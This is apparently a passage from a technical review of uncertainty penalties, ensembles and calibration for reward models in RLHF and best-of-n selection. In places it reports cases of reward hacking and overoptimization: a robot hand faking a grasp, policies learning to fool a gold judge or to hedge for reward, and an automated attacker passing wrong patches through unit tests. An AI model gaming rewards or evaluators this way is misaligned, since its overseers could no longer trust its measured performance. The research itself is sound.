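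Like the standard deviation, the minimum is only meaningful if the members share a zero point. Suppose one member scores responses A and B at 2.5 and 1, and another scores them at 2 and 3. The minimum is 2 for A and 1 for B, so A is selected. Adding 5 to both of the first member's scores leaves the minimum for A at 2 but raises it to 3 for B, so B is selected. The mean is higher for A in both cases. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this kind of reversal with a centring penalty much like the one in *RewardUQ*.

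The same problem appears in robot planning. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) have a robot plan for the worst of several candidate reward functions. If the designer happens to give one action a value of zero under every candidate, the robot takes that action unless the alternative is better under all of them. They conclude that a worst-case rule needs a reference point, and that the best one probably depends on the situation.

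### A formula that contains the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Hahami and colleagues derive several of these rules from one principle. They ask what single number should replace the reward in the RLHF objective when the reward is uncertain, and they imagine an adversary who can swap the believed distribution $p$ for a worse one, $Q$. The adversary pays for the swap in proportion to how far $Q$ is from $p$:

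$$\tilde r = \min_Q \{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, p)\}.$$

The worst affordable distribution is $Q^*(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/b}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. Putting it back into the formula makes the two terms in $\mathbb{E}_Q[r]$ cancel, and leaves

$$\tilde r = -b \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/b}].$$

For the disputed response at $b = 0.5$, each low score gets a weight of $e^{6}$, about 403, and each high score gets $e^{-6}$, about 0.002. Nearly all the probability moves to the two low scores, so the expected reward under $Q^*$ is −3. The adversary's penalty for this shift is $0.5 \times \log(1/0.2)$, or about 0.8. Adding the penalty to the expected reward gives a cautious effective reward of −2.2.

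When $b$ is very large, any change is too expensive and the formula gives the mean. As $b$ approaches zero, changes become free and the formula gives the minimum. In between, Hahami and colleagues expand it as

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2b} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6b^2} - \cdots$$

where $\kappa_3$ measures skew and is negative if the long tail is on the low side. For a bell curve, every term after the variance is zero. The effective reward is then exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2b)$, the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2b)$. For any other distribution this is a shortcut, and for the disputed response it is sometimes a poor one.

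| $b$ | Probability that $Q^*$ puts on the two low scores | Exact rule | Gaussian shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 31% | 1.48 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 99% | −1.40 | −1.08 |
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | −2.20 | −3.96 |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | −2.84 | −27.00 |

At $b = 10$ the shortcut is slightly too generous, and it happens to matter: 1.51 beats the rival's 1.5 and 1.48 does not. Below $b = 0.6$ the shortcut falls under −3, which is lower than any member's score. (These figures divide the squared deviations by ten. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less than the number of members, which would make the shortcut −4.6 at $b = 0.5$.)

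Hahami and colleagues note that no distribution over the members' own scores can justify a value below the lowest of them. They still recommend the shortcut as the default for small ensembles. With three to ten members, a developer can't estimate skew and higher-order terms well, and the exact formula tends to be too high and is very sensitive to a single low score. The recommendation seems reasonable if the members are a small sample from a roughly bell-shaped distribution, because the true distribution could then extend below the lowest score. It fits badly when the members' scores form two separate groups. A simple check is to count how often the penalized score falls below every member's score.

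With $a = 1/b$, exponential utility ranks responses exactly as the cautious effective reward does, because one is an increasing function of the other. Best-of-n so makes the same choices with either. RLHF does not, because it also uses the size of the gaps between rewards, and exponential utility greatly widens the gaps between low rewards.

The weakest step is the choice of $b$. Hahami and colleagues set it equal to $\beta$, the coefficient that keeps the trained policy near the reference policy, and present the resulting $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$ as a principled default that needs no tuning. They acknowledge that the two coefficients play different roles and need not be equal, and that they tie them for simplicity. How far a policy may move is a separate question from how much to distrust a reward model. The default can also make the penalty very large. In the PPO experiments of Coste and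 colleagues, the cautious rules prevented overoptimization with a $\beta$ of 0.01. At that value, the formula gives $\lambda = 50$, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-n tests. Best-of-n has no $\beta$, so the derivation does not determine $b$ there.

The paper is theoretical and reports no training experiment, so it offers no evidence that the default works better than a tuned penalty. Hahami and colleagues also give a second derivation, which treats $e^{r/b}$ as the probability that a response is optimal and averages this probability over the uncertain reward. The result is $+b \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/b}]$, in which uncertainty raises the effective reward. At $b = 0.5$, the disputed response would get 2.9. The other formula is cautious only because it assumes an adversary, and a developer needs a reason to make that assumption.

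### When caution pays

When two options have nearly equal estimated rewards but one estimate is much less certain, that difference alone doesn't make the safer option better. Arguments for caution often start with such a case, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses one to criticize methods that simply maximize the estimated reward.

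Suppose the distribution is a correct posterior, meaning that it accurately reflects what the data and prior knowledge imply about true quality, and that the developer is risk-neutral, caring only about average true quality. Then choosing the response with the highest posterior mean is optimal, because that mean is the response's expected true quality. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, planning for the expected reward over many possible reward functions is the same as planning with their mean. If the ten-member ensemble were a correct posterior, the disputed response would have a true quality of 3 in 80% of such cases and −3 in the other 20%, for an average of 1.8. Choosing the rival out of caution would therefore lose 0.3 on average.

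*Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits* (Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh, 2023) shows that penalizing uncertainty can increase regret even in very simple problems, because an uncertain option may also turn out to be much better than expected. The result concerns a high quantile of regret instead of its average, so it applies even to some risk-averse decision-makers. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) describes a Bayesian method that plans with models sampled from the posterior and uses no explicit penalty, but does not have worst-case guarantees.

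Caution can be worthwhile if losses are asymmetric. Suppose each point of quality below zero does $w$ times as much harm as a point above zero does good. The disputed response is then worth $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 3w$, which falls below 1.5 once $w$ exceeds 1.5. A $w$ well above 1.5 is easy to defend for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but not for one that suggests cat names. Chernozhukov and colleagues show that anyone who is risk-neutral or risk-averse, and whose beliefs follow a normal distribution with the estimated means and variances, will choose as if maximizing the mean minus $k$ standard deviations for some $k$, which is zero for a risk-neutral person.

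Caution can also improve decisions if the reported mean is too high where the spread is wide. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a simple case. One option has a true value of 1 and many observations, another has a true value of 0 and a single observation, and each observation has noise with standard deviation 1. However much data there is on the good option, the bad one looks better about 16% of the time. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate cuts this to about 2%.

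The result depends on the less familiar option being the bad one. Suppose instead that a familiar option is worth exactly 0 and an unfamiliar one is worth either 1 or −1, again with one noisy observation. Choosing whichever looks better is wrong 16% of the time. With the penalty, the developer takes the unfamiliar option only if its estimate exceeds 1. This rule is wrong 2% of the time when the option is bad, but 50% of the time when it is good. If good and bad are equally common, the penalty raises the error rate from 16% to 26%. The two rules have the same error rate when about 72% of unfamiliar options are bad.

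If 80% of them are bad, the error rate is 16% without the penalty and 12% with it. A developer who built the 80% into the estimate, and so had the correct posterior mean, would get 11% with no penalty. In this example, the penalty is a crude substitute for information missing from the estimate. Overoptimization is a reason to expect the same situation in best-of-n and RLHF.

No setting of the penalty is best everywhere. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares rules that subtract a margin for uncertainty, ignore it or add it when no more data can be collected. Up to a logarithmic factor, all three have the best possible worst-case regret. Subtracting works well if the data cover at least one good option thoroughly, and adding works well in the rarer case where the data cover the bad options thoroughly and neglect the good ones. If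 chance decides which options the data cover, subtracting has the better regret bound, though not necessarily the lower actual regret, in at least 94% of cases with 16 options. The comparison uses raw averages, with no prior knowledge to correct them, so it doesn't contradict the case for the correct posterior mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) similarly proves that caution, if set correctly, improves on plain best-of-n in an idealized model with bell-shaped features and linear rewards.

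*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) compares two decision rules in an experiment without language models. Both use the same fitted posterior, but one chooses by the mean and the other by the mean minus 0.75 standard deviations. The penalty helped at all five sample sizes, but the gain shrank from 0.053 to 0.004 as the data grew. With the least data, the mean rule chose an action that the data covered poorly in 49% of test states, compared with 23% for the penalized rule. With the most data, these figures were 2% and 0.1%, which left little reason for the two rules to choose differently.

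Errors shared across an ensemble limit what an uncertainty penalty can do. Eisenstein and colleagues found habits, such as writing answers as lists, that every member of an ensemble rewarded too highly. In such cases, a larger $k$ mostly lowers the scores of other responses. Even when caution works as intended, it can also rule out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

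### Caution about people and caution about errors

So far the ten scores have been guesses at one true quality. Suppose they are the accurate judgements of ten users, eight of whom value the disputed response at 3 and two at −3. The arithmetic is the same, so every rule makes the same choice as before, but the reason for caution has changed because there is no error to guard against. Choosing the rival makes the two users better off by 4.5 each and the other eight worse off by 1.5 each, for a total gain of 9 and a total loss of 12.

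Whether that is a good trade is a question of values. One developer might accept it because the two users would suffer real harm, or because no group should bear all the bad results. Another might refuse it because it lets a minority veto what most people want. More data would establish how many users are in each group, but it would not settle which developer is right. Dorka accepts this kind of trade by choosing a utility that penalizes responses on which people disagree, arguing that even occasional bad responses can put users off.

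Penalizing uncertainty that comes from the reward model's lack of knowledge is a hedge. We can test whether it was worthwhile by checking whether choices made with the penalty have higher true quality than choices made without it.

The two kinds of caution are easy to confuse because their formulas look alike. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) also deals with raters who differ, and it also subtracts a margin in best-of-n. But its margin reflects error in the reward model's estimated parameters, so it is a hedge against ignorance rather than disagreement. A developer whose model reports both kinds of uncertainty can give each its own penalty. A single penalty on the total variance gives the risk of offending a minority and the risk of being wrong the same weight, which few developers would choose deliberately.

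## Choosing a measure of true quality

Comparing decision rules requires a measure of true quality, and every measure has its own errors. An exact verifier compares a mathematical answer with a reference or runs a program against unit tests. The alternatives are human ratings, a "gold" reward model (a larger model that stands in for the truth), and a language-model judge.

| Measure | Cost | Typical error | Claims it can support |
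|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verifier | Very low per response, once someone has written reference answers or tests | Answer checkers reject correct answers, and unit tests accept wrong programs | Whether a rule picks more correct answers in mathematics or code |
| Human ratings | Highest | Raters disagree and can favour responses that only look good | What people like these raters prefer |
| Gold reward model | Low once trained | Biases that the tested reward models may share | How selection with an imperfect copy of a known standard goes wrong |
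| Language-model judge | One model call per response | Wrong answers pass, and different judges make the same mistakes | How rules compare on that judge's scores, or in people's eyes if a sample of human ratings confirms it |

### Exact verifiers

An answer checker rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it often rejects a correct one written in an unexpected form. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested three rule-based checkers on four mathematics datasets. Nearly every answer they accepted was correct, but they rejected between 5% and 22% of the correct ones. *TinyV* (2025) gives an example of a correct formula that was rejected even though it differed from the reference only in its spacing.

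A checker's settings also affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit in which four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting incorrect solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, an automated attacker got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks.

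How much a checker's errors distort a comparison depends on whether they affect the rules equally. Suppose a checker rejects a share $\rho^-$ of correct responses and accepts a share $\rho^+$ of incorrect ones, whatever the responses look like. The measured gap between two rules is then the true gap times $1-\rho^+-\rho^-$. For example, suppose rule A picks a correct response on 60% of prompts and rule B on 50%. If the checker randomly rejects a tenth of correct answers and accepts no incorrect ones, the measured rates are 54% and 45%, so the gap shrinks to 9 points but A still ranks first. Now suppose the checker rejects only correct answers written as decimals, which make up a third of A's correct picks and none of B's. The measured rates are then 40% for A and 50% for B, so B ranks first even though A is better.

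A verifier provides evidence about final answers but not about tone or clarity, and a correct answer may rest on faulty reasoning. Good results in mathematics may also fail to carry over to tasks without an answer key.

### Human ratings

Only human ratings measure directly what people prefer, but small differences take many labels to detect. If people prefer rule A's picks to rule B's in 52% of comparisons, an evaluator needs about 4,900 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. If the true rate is 60%, about 200 are enough. Raters need to see only the prompts on which the two rules pick different responses, which saves a lot of work when the rules usually agree.

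Adding raters reduces random disagreement but doesn't remove mistakes that most people make. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

### The gold reward model

Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, keeping 10% for testing. They then used a smaller model's scores for best-of-n or reinforcement learning and tracked how the gold score changed.

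In this setup the gold score is true quality by definition, so the team could measure it for any number of responses, including best-of-n runs with n up to 60,000. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the smaller reward model. The score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. Since $d$ is about 1.35 at n = 16 and 3.16 at n = 60,000, even an enormous increase in n moves the policy only moderately further along this curve.

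Later researchers adopted the design, and it remains a cheap way to study how overoptimization works. Coste and colleagues explain that the gold model is usually much larger than the models trained on its labels, because human preferences are too complex for a network to capture fully and the size difference imitates this. But the design doesn't measure the gap between the labels and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that the results might not transfer to real settings, because reward models can be strongly correlated with one another. For example, if the gold model and the tested model both overrate long answers, the test will score that preference as correct.

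Gold models also tend to give equally good answers different scores, so a measure of true quality has to allow ties. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the reward model Skywork V1 score answers to a request for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. If Skywork V1 were the gold model, a rule that picked Farah would incur 18 points of regret, although both answers are right. On a benchmark with several acceptable answers per prompt, the team counted two scores as tied if they differed by less than a tenth of the spread of scores for that prompt. Four leading reward models tied only 35% to 45% of the pairs that the benchmark treats as equally good.

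Viswanathan and colleagues also built a test with a known standard and no gold model. They trained reward models on a mix of comparisons. In most, the preferred response followed the user's instructions, which a program can verify. In the other 10% or 20%, it used hedging words such as "possibly", which a program can count. With 20% hedging comparisons, policies trained on these rewards first got better at following instructions, then got worse as they hedged more. An evaluator can measure both the intended goal and the planted error directly, though a planted error may be easier to exploit than a natural one.

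### Language-model judges

Judges can grade open-ended responses, but they often accept bad ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a judge with a rule-based checker on 500 mathematics problems. The checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. The judge wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168, so it was wrong about half the time. At least 81 answers were correct, so at most 419 were incorrect, and the judge accepted at least 40% of those.

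A judge's error rate also depends on which model wrote the responses. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong responses from a weak language model but only 17% of those from a strong one. In another, policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the gold judge, which was supposed to detect such exploitation.

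Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people. The judges' mistakes overlapped so much that their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. They were wrong on 9.1% of the items on which all nine agreed. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies.

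Two thirds of the items came from the groups with medium or high human disagreement, where the majority label is open to question. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges' votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Human labels were less redundant. Kohli estimates that ten were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes.

### Why agreement within an ensemble is not enough

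It would be cheaper to skip the outside measure and trust an ensemble of reward models wherever its members agree. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why this doesn't work. They write member $j$'s score for a response as

$$R_j = q + b_j + e_j,$$

where $q$ is true quality, $b_j$ is an offset that is the same for every response to the prompt, and $e_j$ is an error that varies between responses. Suppose the ensemble has $J$ members, each with error variance $s^2$, and $r$ is the average correlation between two members' errors. Then

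$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error}) = s^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{(J-1)r}{J}\right).$$

This comes from adding up $J$ variances of $s^2$ and $J(J-1)$ covariances that average $rs^2$, then dividing by $J^2$. Disagreement is the average squared distance between the members' scores and their mean. If all members have the same offset, its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{s^2(J-1)(1-r)}{J}.$$

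The two quantities add up to $s^2$. For a given $s^2$, any correlation that lowers disagreement raises the error variance of the mean by the same amount. With five members and $s^2 = 1$:

| Error correlation $r$ | Variance of the mean error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the members disagree half as much as independent members do, but the variance of their mean error is three times as large. Adding more members of the same kind can't bring that variance below 0.5.

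Disagreement can still be a good warning if responses differ in $s^2$. Suppose $r$ is 0.5 throughout, but $s^2$ is 1 for familiar kinds of response and 4 for unfamiliar ones. Disagreement rises from 0.4 to 1.6 and the variance of the mean error rises from 0.6 to 2.4, so a wide spread correctly marks the riskier responses. Checking whether a real ensemble behaves like this requires evidence beyond its own scores.

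Afrin and Shihab prove this last point. For any quantity $h$ that varies between responses and averages zero, adding $h$ to true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Suppose all five members give response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The true qualities may be 2 and 1, with no errors, or they may be 1 and 2, with every member overrating A by 1 and underrating B by 1. The members agree perfectly in both cases, but choosing A has a regret of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. Telling the cases apart requires an outside measure of quality or an assumption about the structure of the errors.

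A wider search gives these errors more room to do harm. Suppose the mean error has variance $v$ and follows a bell curve, or at least has tails no heavier than one. If the ensemble picks a worse response over a better one, its errors on the two must differ by at least the quality lost. Regret therefore can't exceed the gap between the largest and smallest errors among the $K$ candidates. Afrin and Shihab use this to derive

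$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le 2\sqrt{2v\log K}.$$

With 16 candidates, the bound is 2.1 for $v = 0.2$ and 3.6 for $v = 0.6$. Going from 16 to 256 candidates multiplies it by 1.4. The bound is loose, since average regret never exceeded 12% of it in simulations with bell-shaped errors. It also covers search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and have light tails given what the search has already found. Training a policy can violate that condition by moving it towards responses that the ensemble scores too highly.

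### Noise in the measure itself

An outside measure has errors too, and they can make an ensemble look worse than it is. Suppose the measure reports $q + \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$ that is unrelated to the ensemble's errors. Subtracting it from each score, along with the offset, gives member $j$ an apparent error of $e_j - \eta$. The same $\eta$ enters every member's apparent error, so for any two members

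$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j - \eta,\; e_k - \eta) = \mathrm{Cov}(e_j, e_k) + \tau^2.$$

The noise adds $\tau^2$ to every variance and every covariance, as a shared error would. Disagreement doesn't change, because it depends only on how the members differ from each other. For the five independent members in the table, a measure with $\tau^2 = 0.4$ raises the apparent variance of the mean error from 0.2 to 0.6, and an evaluator would conclude that the members share errors when they share none.

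Measurement noise that is unrelated to the reward model's errors matters less when the aim is to compare two rules. If the noise averages zero, it doesn't bias the average difference in quality between their picks, though it widens the confidence interval. It does inflate each rule's regret, because noise helps determine which response measures best and raises its score. If 16 responses are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, any rule will show a regret of about 0.9. The difference in regret between the two rules isn't inflated, because both are compared with the same response. Errors that the measure shares with the reward model are more serious. If both overrate long answers, rules that pick long answers will score too well, and more data won't correct this.

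A second measure can remove the unrelated noise. The evaluator computes the ensemble's mean error against each measure and takes the covariance of the two results instead of the variance of one. If the measures' errors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ average zero and are independent of each other and of the ensemble's errors, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\; \bar e - \eta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar e),$$

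where $\bar e$ is the true mean error. In the example this gives the correct 0.2, and subtracting it from the apparent 0.6 shows that the measure's noise variance is 0.4. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true variance of 0.625 and a noise variance of 1, one measure gave an estimate of 1.626 and two gave 0.623.

The independence assumptions are hard to satisfy. If both measures overrate the same responses for reasons unrelated to the ensemble, their shared error stays in the estimate and makes the ensemble look worse than it is. If every ensemble member and both measures overrate lists by the same amount, the error cancels out and the ensemble looks better than it is. The correction is most credible when the two measures work in different ways, as an exact verifier and a judge do.

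### Audits of real reward models

The real models that Afrin and Shihab audited are small. In one audit, they used five reward models from three families to pick from up to 32 responses written by language models with 360 and 500 million parameters. They measured quality on 200 test prompts with a reward model from another family. Increasing the ensemble from one member to four reduced the amount by which it overrated its picks from 1.19 to 0.80 with one language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 with the other. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four members were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They tested only one set of four, so the gains could be due to the particular members added rather than the size of the ensemble.

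Another audit compared two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Mistral, as measures of quality. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, their scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.42. Among prompts with at least one correct response, they ranked a correct response first 73% and 66% of the time, respectively. On open-ended prompts, the correlation was −0.21, so they tended to rank responses in opposite orders. Average regret on these prompts was 4.0 under one measure and 7.3 under the other. This difference may partly reflect the models' different scales, but scale doesn't affect the rank correlation.

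The most careful audit used exact answers to GSM8K problems as true quality. Afrin and Shihab took 320 prompts with 32 responses each, kept 120 prompts for the final test, and compared six ways of combining the scores of five reward models. The plain average picked a correct response on 12 of the 120 test prompts (10.0%). The minimum, an average with a penalty for disagreement, and an average weighted by error covariance each did so on 13 (10.8%). None of the differences from the plain average was statistically significant. Ensembles of five reward models beat single models by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The language model solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so most test prompts had no correct response, and the audit could detect only large differences between rules.

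Afrin and Shihab also tried to use the two-measure method to guarantee an upper limit on regret for this task. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, compared with a typical estimated variance of 0.017. The resulting limit was valid but no tighter than the one already set by the scoring scale, and they estimate that a useful limit would require around 100,000 pairs. So far, only simulations have confirmed that the two-measure correction recovers the right answer.

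### Picking and checking a measure

For tasks with an answer key, an evaluator can use a verifier as the main measure and a judge as the second. For open-ended tasks, a sensible choice is a judge from a different model family than the reward models and the policy, along with human ratings of a sample. Judges from different companies still often make the same mistakes, so the evaluator can use the human ratings to check whether the judge and the reward models overrate the same responses.

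The evaluator should next estimate the measure's noise on the responses the rules pick, because selection concentrates errors there. Checking 200 verdicts by hand estimates an error rate of 10% to within about 4 percentage points. The evaluator should count wrong rejections and wrong acceptances separately for each rule, since uneven errors can reverse the rules' ranking. Running a judge twice on the same responses shows how much its scores vary by chance but doesn't reveal a consistent bias toward long answers.

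The evaluator then ranks the reward models again under the second measure, keeping the responses and decision rules the same. If the order holds and the two measures fail in different ways, the result is less likely to come from a quirk of either one. If the order changes, the evaluator can say which model is best only under a particular measure. Further human ratings are then most useful on the prompts where the two measures favour different responses.

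## Checking calibration before any downstream test

A downstream test needs new responses and a measure of their true quality. Before collecting these, an evaluator can check a reward model's uncertainty against existing labelled pairs. This takes one scoring run and can rule out a model early. If raters agree with a model on only 60% of the pairs where its certainty is 95%, that certainty is too unreliable for deciding which scores to trust. Passing the check is much weaker evidence that a model is useful, because even a perfectly calibrated model may not help with any decision.

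### Calibration error and proper scores

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator converts the scores for each pair into a predicted probability that raters prefer the first response, sorts these predictions into bins, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{freq}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ of the $n$ predictions fall into bin $m$, conf is their average, and freq is how often raters preferred the first response. If 600 predictions average 0.6 and come true 60% of the time, and 400 average 0.9 and come true 80% of the time, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04.

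Benchmarks usually store the preferred response first, so every label would be the same. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a copy of each pair in the opposite order with the opposite label. On this doubled set, a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has an ECE of zero, although it can't tell a good response from a bad one.

*this-that-model-1.0* (2026), a report on a small decision model, defines proper scoring rules as scores whose expected value is best only when a model reports the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If 70% of raters prefer response A, predicting 0.7 gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, while 0.5 and 0.9 both give 0.25. The expected log losses are 0.61, 0.69 and 0.76, so log loss penalizes the overconfident prediction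 most. A wrong prediction made with 99.9% certainty scores just under 1 on the Brier score and 6.9 on log loss, which has no upper limit.

Proper scores also reward sharpness, meaning narrow intervals or probabilities far from 0.5. Suppose two reward models both rank 70% of pairs correctly. The first gives its choice a probability of 0.7 every time. The second gives 0.9 on half the pairs, where it is right 90% of the time, and 0.5 on the rest, where it is right 50% of the time. Both have an ECE of zero, but the second has a lower Brier score (0.17 against 0.21), and only its probabilities show which pairs a person should look at.

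An evaluator should choose the score in advance, since the choice can change which model ranks first. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained language models on different scoring rules and tested them on 965 forecasting questions. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest ECE.

In published results, low ECE tends to go with high accuracy. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), a baseline had an ECE of 26.7% and an accuracy of 69.6% on RewardBench, while two versions of a new model had ECEs of 10.6% and 5.2% and accuracies of 81.0% and 90.9%. These ECEs concern the probability that a response is bad, normal or good, so they aren't comparable with ECEs for preferences. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, found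 a strong but imperfect correlation between calibration and accuracy among reward models on RewardBench 2. The correlation was weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions, perhaps because a small error there can ruin a response that looks nearly right.

### Coverage and width

For a model that reports intervals, coverage is the share of responses whose true quality falls inside the interval. A 90% interval should have 90% coverage. But a model that gives every response the interval from 0 to 10 on a ten-point scale has 100% coverage. Its lower bounds are all equal, so a cautious user who compares them can't choose between responses, and a system that consults a person whenever two intervals overlap would always do so. A model could also reach exactly 90% coverage by reporting the whole scale for a random 90% of responses and an impossible range for the rest.

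Coverage therefore has to be reported alongside width. A standard proper score for a 90% interval is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the true quality falls outside it, and lower is better. An interval that spans the whole scale, 10 points wide, always scores 10. An interval 3 points wide that misses a tenth of the time, by an average of 1 point when it does, averages 5.

Average coverage can also hide failures. If coverage is 99% on the easy three quarters of prompts and 63% on the hard quarter, it still averages 90%. Conformal methods, which set the width of an interval from its errors on a calibration set, normally guarantee only the average. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, even the average guarantee requires the calibration responses and the new response to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Coverage for each kind of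 response needs further assumptions, including that the reward distribution has a single peak, which two groups of raters with opposite views would violate.

### How RewardUQ scores an interval

RewardUQ gives each response the interval $r \pm \beta u$, where $r$ is the reward and $u$ is the uncertainty estimate. The multiplier $\beta$ is 2 for the ensemble of small heads and for dropout, and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The team set these values by hand, so the intervals have no stated coverage level to test.

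The next step turns two reward intervals into bounds on a preference probability. The upper bound compares the top of A's interval with the bottom of B's, and the lower bound does the reverse:

$$\overline{p} = \sigma(\overline{r}_A - \underline{r}_B), \qquad \underline{p} = \sigma(\underline{r}_A - \overline{r}_B).$$

If A's interval is 1.5 ± 0.4 and B's is 0.5 ± 0.2, the predicted probability that raters prefer A is $\sigma(1.0)$, or 0.73, and the bounds are $\sigma(0.4) = 0.60$ and $\sigma(1.6) = 0.83$. With intervals twice as wide, the bounds become 0.45 and 0.90. These bounds are conservative because they assume the reward model overrates one response and underrates the other as much as the intervals allow. Central predictions such as 0.73 use only the rewards, so their ECE doesn't test the interval widths.

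RewardUQ calls a prediction confident if the two reward intervals don't overlap, which is the same as both probability bounds lying on one side of 0.5. Each pair then falls into one of four groups: confident and right, confident and wrong, unconfident and right, or unconfident and wrong. Dividing each count by the number of pairs gives four rates. (Accuracy on the most confident half of the pairs is a related check that matters for abstaining.)

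Bound calibration error sorts the upper bounds into bins and adds up the amounts by which the observed preference rate exceeds the average bound, weighted by bin size. If the upper bounds in a bin average 0.80 and raters prefer the first response 85% of the time, the excess is 0.05. If they prefer it 60% of the time, the excess is zero. Lower bounds give the same result because each pair appears in both orders. A model that gives bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair always has zero error, so this measure has the same weakness as a coverage test.

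The ranking score makes up for this by rewarding confidence. With $T$ right predictions, $F$ wrong ones, $CT$ and $CF$ the confident ones among them, and a trade-off parameter $a$ between 0 and 1,

$$RS_a = \frac{CT}{T + aF} - \frac{CF}{F + aT}.$$

If a model is right on 800 of 1,000 pairs (500 confidently) and wrong on 200 (40 confidently), its score at $a = 0$ is 500/800 − 40/200 = 0.425. At $a = 0.2$, the value RewardUQ uses, the score is 500/840 − 40/360, or about 0.484. At $a = 1$, it is 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46.

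| Model | Right (confident) | Wrong (confident) | $a=0$ | $a=0.2$ | $a=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 800 (500) | 200 (40) | 0.425 | 0.484 | 0.460 |
| Less accurate, same shares confident | 600 (375) | 400 (80) | 0.425 | 0.398 | 0.295 |
| More confident throughout | 800 (660) | 200 (80) | 0.425 | 0.563 | 0.580 |
| All spreads set to zero | 800 (800) | 200 (200) | 0 | 0.397 | 0.600 |
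| Very wide intervals | 800 (0) | 200 (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At $a = 0$, the score is unaffected by the loss of 200 right answers in the second row. At $a = 1$, the model that reports no uncertainty scores best in the table. The RewardUQ appendix describes both problems and presents $a = 0.2$ as a compromise. At that value, the worked example scores higher than those two models, but the more confident model ranks first despite making twice as many confident errors.

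### What the comparison found

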